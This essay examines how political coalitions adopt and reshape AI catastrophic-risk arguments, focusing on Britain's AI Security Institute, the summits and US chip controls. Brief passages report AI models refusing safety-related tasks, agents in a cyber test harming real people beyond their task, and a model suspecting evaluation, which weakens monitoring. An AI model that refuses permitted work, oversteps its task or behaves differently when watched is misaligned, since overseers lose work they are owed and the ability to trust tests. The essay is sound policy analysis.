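# Which political coalitions take up AI safety arguments, and how they change them

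## Coalitions, expert communities and the argument about catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people use it to do great harm or because the systems themselves act against their makers' wishes. For roughly twenty years, the people making this argument were mostly a small network of researchers, funders and campaigners known as the AI safety community. Since 2023 it has had political backers too. Security officials, AI companies, populists, civil-society groups and the Chinese party-state have each taken up parts of it, usually for their own reasons.

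Political scientists know this pattern from older disputes over whaling, alcohol, nuclear arms and the ozone layer. Their theories can help explain who takes up an expert warning and why the resulting rule so often differs from the one the experts asked for, but they cannot settle whether the warning about AI is correct.

### The argument in its original form

The worry is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more efficient. A few years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a self-improving AI produces ever better successors. But the version politicians encountered in 2023 came largely from two institutes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute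 (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. In 2005 MIRI turned to the danger that such a system might wipe out humanity, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, drew on years of exchanges with MIRI's members for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea to a much wider public.

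In the loss-of-control part of the argument, companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every intellectual task, and they may well succeed. They cannot write a system's goals in directly, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no one able to switch the system off, so a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to seek all three, even without malice. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses MIRI's own statement of the problem, in which misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity either directly or as a side effect of something else. Both institutes also thought that capabilities might jump suddenly, leaving no time for corrections. Campos and Schiff compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which went from mediocre to better than the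 world's champions at Go in a few dozen hours of training.

Misuse is a simpler claim than loss of control. In a misuse scenario, the system follows the instructions of a terrorist, a criminal or a hostile state that wants a biological weapon or a way into the power grid. One can believe this without any view about whether AI systems would pursue goals of their own. The political difference is large because misuse has a human culprit, and governments already employ thousands of people to stop such culprits. If anyone is to blame for loss of control, it is whoever builds the system, which may be a national champion or the government itself.

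The community and its allies drew a range of policies from the two claims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its follow-up paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, called for outside audits, control over access to large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. MIRI went further than any of them and, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, called for an international response that would halt AI development or strictly limit it.

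These policies don't all depend on the same beliefs. Testing a model before release suits concerns about misuse, since a tester can check whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. It is less suited to concerns about loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might behave safely during the test but not afterwards. Licensing makes permission to train or sell a model conditional on passing the test, so it has the same weaknesses. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it can't cover a harm large enough to bankrupt the company or leave no courts standing. Compute limits can address either concern, since training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which officials can count. A pause makes most sense to someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control these systems, and a government that worries only about terrorists has much less reason to want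 one.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies signed it, along with hundreds of professors. It proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

### How the AI safety community formed

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this network in 2024 as a community with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to overlapping circles: effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions; and the academic study of existential risk. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models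 in order to reduce the risk, and spends evenings on the community's forums. One day the student notices that people on those forums now influence how industry, universities and governments think about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues studied four kinds of activity through which the AI safety community makes and spreads its ideas. Web forums and career advice bring people in and point them towards useful jobs. Forecasting attaches dates and probabilities to the community's concerns. Safety research turns those concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay outsiders to work on them. They argue that these practices reinforce one another, and that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have become so intertwined that anyone judging the claims has to understand the culture. They also describe how members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Frazier (2024),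 in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes their conclusion that this dispersal "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI."

The community has had links to AI companies from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in promising $1 billion to a new non-profit, OpenAI. Two of the community's best-known researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Amodei then left to found a competitor, Anthropic. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which incubated an organisation that tests companies' models, and in 2024 he joined the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

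Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for much of the growth. According to Campos and Schiff, the foundation began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given about $330 million by 2023. The money went to fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and $30 million of Open Philanthropy's grants went to OpenAI. The Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a second large source for a short while in 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the large funders moved quickly into policy work. So when ministers and senators looked for experts in 2023, they found people with salaried posts and a worked-out position, many of whom had current or former colleagues inside the AI companies.

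### Experts whom governments consult

The political scientist Peter Haas calls groups of this kind epistemic communities. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue on international policy coordination, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

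Haas's mechanism starts with officials' uncertainty about the consequences of a problem, which they often notice only after a shock. They turn to specialists, who explain how the parts of the problem connect and sometimes where the officials' own interests lie. If the specialists then win posts in agencies and advisory bodies, their view can outlast the crisis. In the standard example, atmospheric scientists helped persuade governments to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Scientists employed by industry stuck to their findings even though their employer stood to lose money. For Haas, members of an epistemic community differ from an interest group in that they would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

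In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) draws on the literature to list the conditions under which expert communities persuade. They do better when the issue is new and politically salient, when they have access to all the decision-makers who matter, and when they arrive while the terms of the debate are still being settled. It also helps if their rivals are weak and divided, if they have respected quantitative data, and if their goals fit the norms of existing institutions. The AI safety community in 2023 did well on novelty and timing. It did badly on data, since nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, and a pause in AI development did not fit any ministry's norms. The need to fit existing norms implies that institutions will filter what experts bring them, as the EU's did with general-purpose models. The conditions may not hold equally everywhere,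 and a thesis by Kalish compares expert influence in the United States and China.

Haas notes that leaders sometimes ask experts for advice to justify what they already want, and can blame the advisers if the policy fails. Experts can also lose influence after winning the argument. Cross gives the example of the specialists who convinced governments to include services in world trade talks, whose influence faded once governments had accepted the idea.

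Critics question whether the AI safety community qualifies as an expert community, saying it has too few funders and too much internal agreement to speak with the independence that gives experts their authority. Campos and Schiff cite the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and the criticism that only a minority of the people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research. Much of the field's work appears on its own forums without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Haas himself accepts that the leanings of funding bodies affect which questions specialists pursue, and Cross holds that experts lose authority when their policy goals come from anything other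 than their expertise.

There are decent replies. Frazier points to the community's spread across countries and disciplines, and to members who build AI for a living and would lose by strict regulation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, did not owe their reputations to Open Philanthropy. Members of the alleged monoculture also disagree a good deal about whether Anthropic and OpenAI make the world safer and whether to stop development altogether. Cross expects cohesion to make experts more persuasive, because officials tend to trust a group whose members agree. Cohesion can therefore increase a community's influence while reducing its credibility with anyone who looks closely at where the agreement came from.

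A harder problem is that Haas's test depends on how experts respond to contrary evidence. For human extinction, the decisive evidence would be the extinction itself, and no experts would survive to revise their views. Indirect evidence exists, such as how models behave in experiments, but people with different starting assumptions interpret it differently. The test therefore separates experts from lobbyists much less clearly for loss of control than it did for ozone. It works better for misuse, because researchers can measure whether a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

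### Coalitions, frames and convenient allies

Some of Haas's critics argue that an epistemic community has influence only as part of a political coalition, and that it then bargains like everyone else. Studies of coalitions usually start from the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as people from any kind of organisation who share certain beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate their actions. Legislators, scientists, company staff and journalists can all belong to one.

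Their beliefs have three layers. *Deep core* beliefs are general values, such as how much nature matters compared with prosperity. *Policy core* beliefs apply those values to one field. *Secondary* beliefs concern the means. In the long dispute over building around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, a conservationist's deep core might include the belief that wild places have intrinsic worth. The policy core might be that development was ruining the lake and government had to restrain it, and the secondary beliefs might include support for a particular limit on how much of a plot an owner could pave. Sabatier and Anne Brasher traced the dispute from 1964 to 1985 and found that a vague consensus had turned into clearly separate camps.

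Under pressure, people give up their secondary beliefs first. A paving limit is a tool, and members can accept a different one without giving up much. The policy core holds the coalition together, so a member who drops it has more or less changed sides. For AI, this predicts that the community's members will trade away a compute threshold or a reporting deadline long before they concede that the danger is small. Weible and Nohrstedt list other expectations that matter for AI. Government agencies usually take more moderate positions than their allies in interest groups. Leaders of cause-driven groups can change their stated views less easily than leaders of groups with material interests, which suggests that a company can alter its position on regulation more easily than a campaign can. Both sides also tend to overrate their opponents' power and malice, a habit known in the framework as the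 "devil shift".

The evidence for all this is mixed, with studies finding stable coalitions in some fields and defections in others. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, judges the approach largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses relatively trivial, with little empirical confirmation. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) add eleven case studies in an edited book of the same title. Under the framework, researchers should observe a field for at least ten years. The open letter on a pause is less than four years old, so nobody can yet say whether any alliance over AI is stable.

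People frame an issue when they give reasons that emphasize some of its aspects, so that a particular diagnosis and remedy seem natural. Environmental messages usually emphasize care and harm. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer showed Americans a message thativstead presented pollution as contamination, a matter of purity, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

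It is not clear that this approach works for arguments about existential risk from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about that risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the reasons guests give may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, if the disagreement is about forecasts, a new appeal to values won't resolve it, though it may win a politician's vote for a measure without changing that politician's view of the danger.

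Securitization is a powerful kind of framing. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker presents it as an existential threat to something the audience values and the audience accepts this. That acceptance makes possible emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. In January 2000 the UN Security Council devoted a meeting to AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a threat to peace. The security label brought attention and the prospect of money. The political scientist Stefan Elbe later warned that it could also put soldiers and intelligence services in charge of the response, and put the health of armies ahead of everyone else's.

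The catastrophic-risk argument is easy to recast in terms of national security because it already relies on the word "existential". The AI safety community uses the word for threats to humanity, but a defence ministry has a nation to protect. When the argument is applied to the nation instead, a rival's AI becomes the threat and the nation's own AI looks like protection. The policy conclusion can therefore reverse while the vocabulary stays the same.

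All these theories assume that allies agree on something. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the American economist Bruce Yandle, showed how little agreement they need. It drew on laws that restrict the sale of alcohol. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Baptists supported such laws because they thought drink was evil, while bootleggers benefited from higher incomes. The two groups never have to meet. The Baptists give legislators a reason they can state publicly, and the bootleggers quietly profit. Yandle's examples went back to the thirteenth century, when London weavers obtained protection for their trade through a clause on cloth in Magna Carta. By the time Yandle published *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* in 1999, other scholars had applied the idea to antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

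In AI policy, people usually cast the community as the Baptists. The suspected bootleggers are large companies that could afford a licence their smaller competitors could not. The suspicion is reasonable, but it proves less than people who voice it tend to think, because somebody profits from nearly every rule and a bootlegger's profit doesn't make the Baptist wrong. It is most useful as a reason to check a rule's detailed wording, where a commercial ally has both the motive and the lawyers to get its way. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, a working paper from George Washington University, adds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. An alliance that depends on a particular moral argument may therefore need a new one after an election.

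### What happens to an argument that others adopt

A coalition *absorbs* an argument when it takes it up from other people and uses it for its own policy aims. Three changes are common when this happens. To illustrate them, suppose that the AI safety community asks for compulsory licences for frontier models because humans might lose control of them.

*Reframing* gives a new reason for the same proposal. A senator, for example, backs the licence to stop foreign spies from stealing the models. *Dilution* weakens the obligation but keeps the original reason. The law's preamble still describes loss of control as a danger, but a company now only has to publish a safety framework, its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and nobody checks whether it follows the plan. *Bundling* joins the licence to other demands, such as protection for children or jobs, so that they pass or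 fail together. One bill can go through all three changes. A reframed rule may lapse when the new reason no longer applies, for instance if relations with the foreign power improve. The public may believe a diluted rule has dealt with the problem, and a bundled rule can fail because of an unrelated clause.

Four questions bring these changes to light in any particular episode:

1. Who adopted the argument?
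2. Which part survived: misuse, loss of control, or only a general sense of danger?
3. What did the two sides trade for the alliance?
4. What became binding, on whom, and with what penalty?

The last question calls for the most skepticism, because speeches and declarations are easy to make. Frazier found in May 2024 that the pause letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow AI's momentum.

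Even when a binding law passes, that does not prove the community caused it. Campos and Schiff illustrate the problem with research grants. If Alice wins a grant for work that ten other teams are also doing, her contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her, which may be close to nothing. People still argue this way about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Some say it sped up a dangerous race. Others answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant bought a say in the company's approach to safety and did little harm.

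Laws raise the same problem on a larger scale. ChatGPT alarmed legislators independently of any philosopher's arguments, and security agencies had their own reasons to watch a technology that writes computer code. Haas recommends establishing who belonged to the community and what they believed, tracing their contacts with officials, listing the plausible outcomes that their influence prevented, and testing rival explanations. He also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. That comparison is hard to make for AI, because Frazier finds that officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and, to a lesser extent, Japan share the community's concerns.

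A meeting or a signature is weak evidence that the community influenced a policy, because it shows little more than access. A distinctive detail, such as a definition or a compute threshold, is stronger evidence if it appeared in the community's papers before it appeared in a bill. An official's support for a rule that hurts their own constituency is also some evidence of influence. Dates matter most. If a minister wanted the policy before the first briefing on extinction, the community probably supplied only the wording.

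## Britain and the AI summits: from safety to security

The timing of Britain's change in policy suggests that the AI safety community had real influence. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government said in a white paper that it was "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to give the country "sovereign capabilities" in AI. By June Sunak had turned the Taskforce towards safety and promised to host the first international summit on AI safety.

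Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe what happened in between. The pause letter came out in March and the one-sentence statement on extinction at the end of May. Also in May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk was, and argued that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak then put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge of the Taskforce. Anderljung also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so this account comes from inside the community, but the dates are public.

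In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already proposed that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI, as a realistic role for a country that couldn't match American or Chinese investment. The same committee thought the prospect of superintelligent machines was a distraction from more mundane problems. The AI safety community and the AI companies changed the subject of a meeting that Britain already wanted to host.

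### Bletchley and the Safety Institute

British officials have usually defined AI safety broadly. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) gives the government's interpretation as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The agenda for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was much narrower. In its introduction to the event, the UK government chose to focus on misuse and loss of control, the two halves of the catastrophic-risk argument. Twenty-nine signatories, including the United States, the EU and China, then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but the declaration put no obligation on any company.

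Britain also created an institution. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a Lords committee, said that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first job was to set up ways of testing powerful new models before their launch.

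In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak had said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He reconciled these positions through the institute. It had £100 million, far more than its American and EU counterparts, and it hired well from the leading laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved as fast as a startup.

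### What changed with the name

Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Four months later, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the original mandate, and its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the new one.

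| Subject | Mandate of November 2023 | Mandate of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | First of four areas for evaluation | Kept, at the head of the list |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the second area, "societal impacts", with privacy, manipulation and harm to democracy | Dropped by name, along with freedom of speech |
| Strength of safeguards | Third area | No change announced |
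| Loss of control | Fourth area, covering deception, self-replication and resistance to human intervention | Missing from the press release |
| Crime | Cyber-criminality, as one kind of misuse | New team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Defence and security bodies | National security given as a reason for the state to run its own tests | Named partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre |
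| Power over releases | None | None |

Kyle denied that much had changed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name better fit the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. The early papers partly support them, since they put both "safety and security" in scope. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's testing since November 2023 as covering areas critical to national security and public safety, and does not mention bias in that description. But staff wrote the report after the renaming, when they had good reason to describe the past that way.

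The ministers' version doesn't match the record on bias. The institute's founding mandate included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. After Bletchley, the government told the UK Parliament that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

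In a letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in the department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. These programmes are a weak substitute for including bias in the mandate of a well-funded testing body. Eighteen months later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI harms as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated regulation. The committee heard, for example, of AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

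Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Loss of control was therefore still a concern after the renaming, but it had moved from the founding mandate to the last paragraphs of a letter that few people would read.

The announcement also bundled the change with efforts to promote AI use. Kyle presented the change as a way to build public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption, and in the same press release he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The department that houses the institute thus became a partner of a company whose models the institute tests. Fortune (2025) found Kyle's words very similar to the Trump administration's warnings against being risk-averse.

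### The institute's work since the renaming

The institute's work on loss of control grew after its name changed in February 2025, which suggests that the new name did not dilute the safety argument. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for research on making advanced systems behave as their developers intend. This subject is very close to the AI safety community's original concern and has little to do with fraud.

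The institute also began testing whether AI models would themselves sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues set four frontier models to work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety-related tasks. The experiment involved no malicious user, so a body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have little reason to run it.

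In August 2026 the institute reported a failure in one of its cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. Staff paused the riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October they could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

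Then on 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. An AI agent is *monitorable* to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. In practice the monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, the reasoning text it produces while planning them, or both, and blocks harmful steps before they happen. This works only if the reasoning text reflects what the agent is going to do and the agent behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues state that "Alignment is not solved", and they found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

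The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model suspects it is being tested, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will act in real use. This is a problem for the institute because tests are its main product.

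The renaming therefore mostly changed how the institute's work was presented. It may even have protected the research on loss of control, since a security institute was easier to defend than a safety institute in the politics of early 2025, though this can't be tested. But the change did hurt people worried about discrimination. The other group with a stake in the original mandate, people worried about loss of control, lost very little.

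### Testing without power

A more serious complaint is that, under both mandates, the institute depends on companies to give it access and can't stop them from releasing a model it considers dangerous. The founding paper stated openly that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including no legal power to demand access, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also wanted controls on how companies use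 models internally before release. Such controls matter more now that companies use AI to build their next models, because a dangerous model could do damage before there is any release to block.

The best defence of the voluntary arrangement is that it has worked better than most people expected. The committee credits voluntary cooperation, along with the institute's access to talent, for work that it calls "invaluable". Companies share things with a helpful tester that they might keep from an inspector. A legal power would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese firms build most of the strongest models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop companies from training one abroad. However, the limits of a law don't show that companies will keep cooperating voluntarily when a test result threatens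 an expensive launch, which is the case that matters most.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, object to the AI safety argument itself. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, starts from nuclear engineering, where someone has to decide how much risk the public will accept before engineers can call a reactor safe. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should measure the risk and a democratic society should decide how much is tolerable.

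No one has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations filled the gap themselves and justified this with an arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction. These groups also borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and gave them looser meanings. Armed forces can then adopt systems that appear to have passed a safety process but would fail the standards for other military equipment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised this concern about Britain, treating the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

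The missing threshold is a real problem in Britain, and a committee of MPs not particularly hostile to the AI safety community put it first on its list of gaps. The military half of the argument fits Britain less well. Kyle described the laboratory's role as assessing what advanced AI could do in dangerous fields of science, which is different from approving it for battlefield use. Most of the paper concerns the United States. It also groups companies that want to sell to armies with "AI safety" organisations in general, although some of those organisations want the companies to stop.

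### The law that Labour promised

Before the election, Labour seemed ready to grant the missing powers. As shadow minister, Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements on companies developing powerful AI. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and repeated the promise in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July.

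No bill followed. In office, Kyle spoke of the need for "a sense of humility" towards companies that outspend the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from America. If so, an ordinary theory of interests would predict the outcome. A party in opposition can gain from criticising a voluntary system, but it has less reason to replace that system once it is in government and needs the participating companies to invest.

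Andy Burnham's government inherited the promise and has been no quicker to act on it. In a letter to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September 2026, the AI minister Narayan (2026) said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) examines his bolder claim at the Labour conference soon afterwards that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

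This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is far less than a ban, and a developer with enough money can buy licences. Copyright also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. And a rule meant to get artists paid doesn't affect whether people can control the resulting system.

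By late November the prime minister sounded very different from his minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of Burnham's appearance before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, in which its staff wrote that they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He also said that companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed.

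Burnham then proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of safety, and AI for good. The first restates the loss-of-control argument in plain English, and Burnham, as prime minister, had taken it from a government body with "security" in its name. He offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The principles are not binding so far, and Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the business committee concluded on 18 November.

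### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

While ministers hesitated, the campaign group ControlAI took its case to backbenchers. In *Superintelligent AI*, the group argues that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence because it could cause human extinction. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

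The demand has since become more specific. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligent AI in Britain. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

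That is roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, a small share of Parliament but a large number for a proposal that very few politicians would have signed in 2023. A general call for regulation is easier to sign than a ban, so the two totals don't show that support fell after December. The letter's signatories kept the whole proposal but partly reframed it in the vocabulary of defence ministers, calling superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and saying they want a "coalition of the willing" against it.

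The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which meant it would probably not become law. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law, and bills introduced this way rarely pass without ministers' help. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

Other MPs have continued to raise the subject. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, would ask for binding rules and an international agreement that evening. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a further debate, which Lake would lead. The campaign has won attention and a bill to debate, but it has not yet led to obligations on any company.

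### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institute kept the catastrophic-risk argument under a new name. The summits that Sunak began also continued, but the argument faded from them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a declaration that gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. China did not sign it. The summit still produced the most concrete result of the series, a promise by companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI to write safety frameworks and keep the risks from their frontier models within tolerable levels. The promise was voluntary, and each company could decide what level of risk was tolerable.

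France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The final statement covered inclusive and sustainable AI, with passages on access, jobs and energy use, and had nothing like Bletchley's warning of catastrophe. China signed, but Britain and the United States did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave a speech at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle renamed the institute that same week, so the two British decisions look like parts of one policy.

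By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the name had changed to the AI Impact Summit. India organised it around seven themes, one of them safe and trusted AI, and gave more prominence to spreading the technology's benefits to poorer countries. That is a reasonable goal for most governments, but the emphasis also illustrates a drawback of a large coalition. Few of the participating countries build frontier models, and a text that nearly all of them can sign will reflect the concerns they share.

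Safety returned in 2026, but with the backing of a smaller group. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. As The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call covers only some of the leading developers and neither of the two countries where most of them are based.

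Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". He can't compel them to. That year overlaps with Britain's G20 presidency, and the Commons business committee is already collecting evidence on how Britain might use the presidency to secure a convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

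## US chip export controls: the alliance with China hawks

Part of the AI safety community has for years supported US export controls on chips, alongside China hawks, meaning officials and politicians who judge AI policy mainly by its effect on rivalry with China. American export law has far more force than Britain's institute, which can test a model but can't stop a company from releasing it. Anyone who knowingly ships a restricted chip to China without a licence can go to prison.

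The controls are feasible because a few companies supply nearly all the chips for frontier models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. If Washington can influence these companies and their governments, it can largely decide who trains the biggest models.

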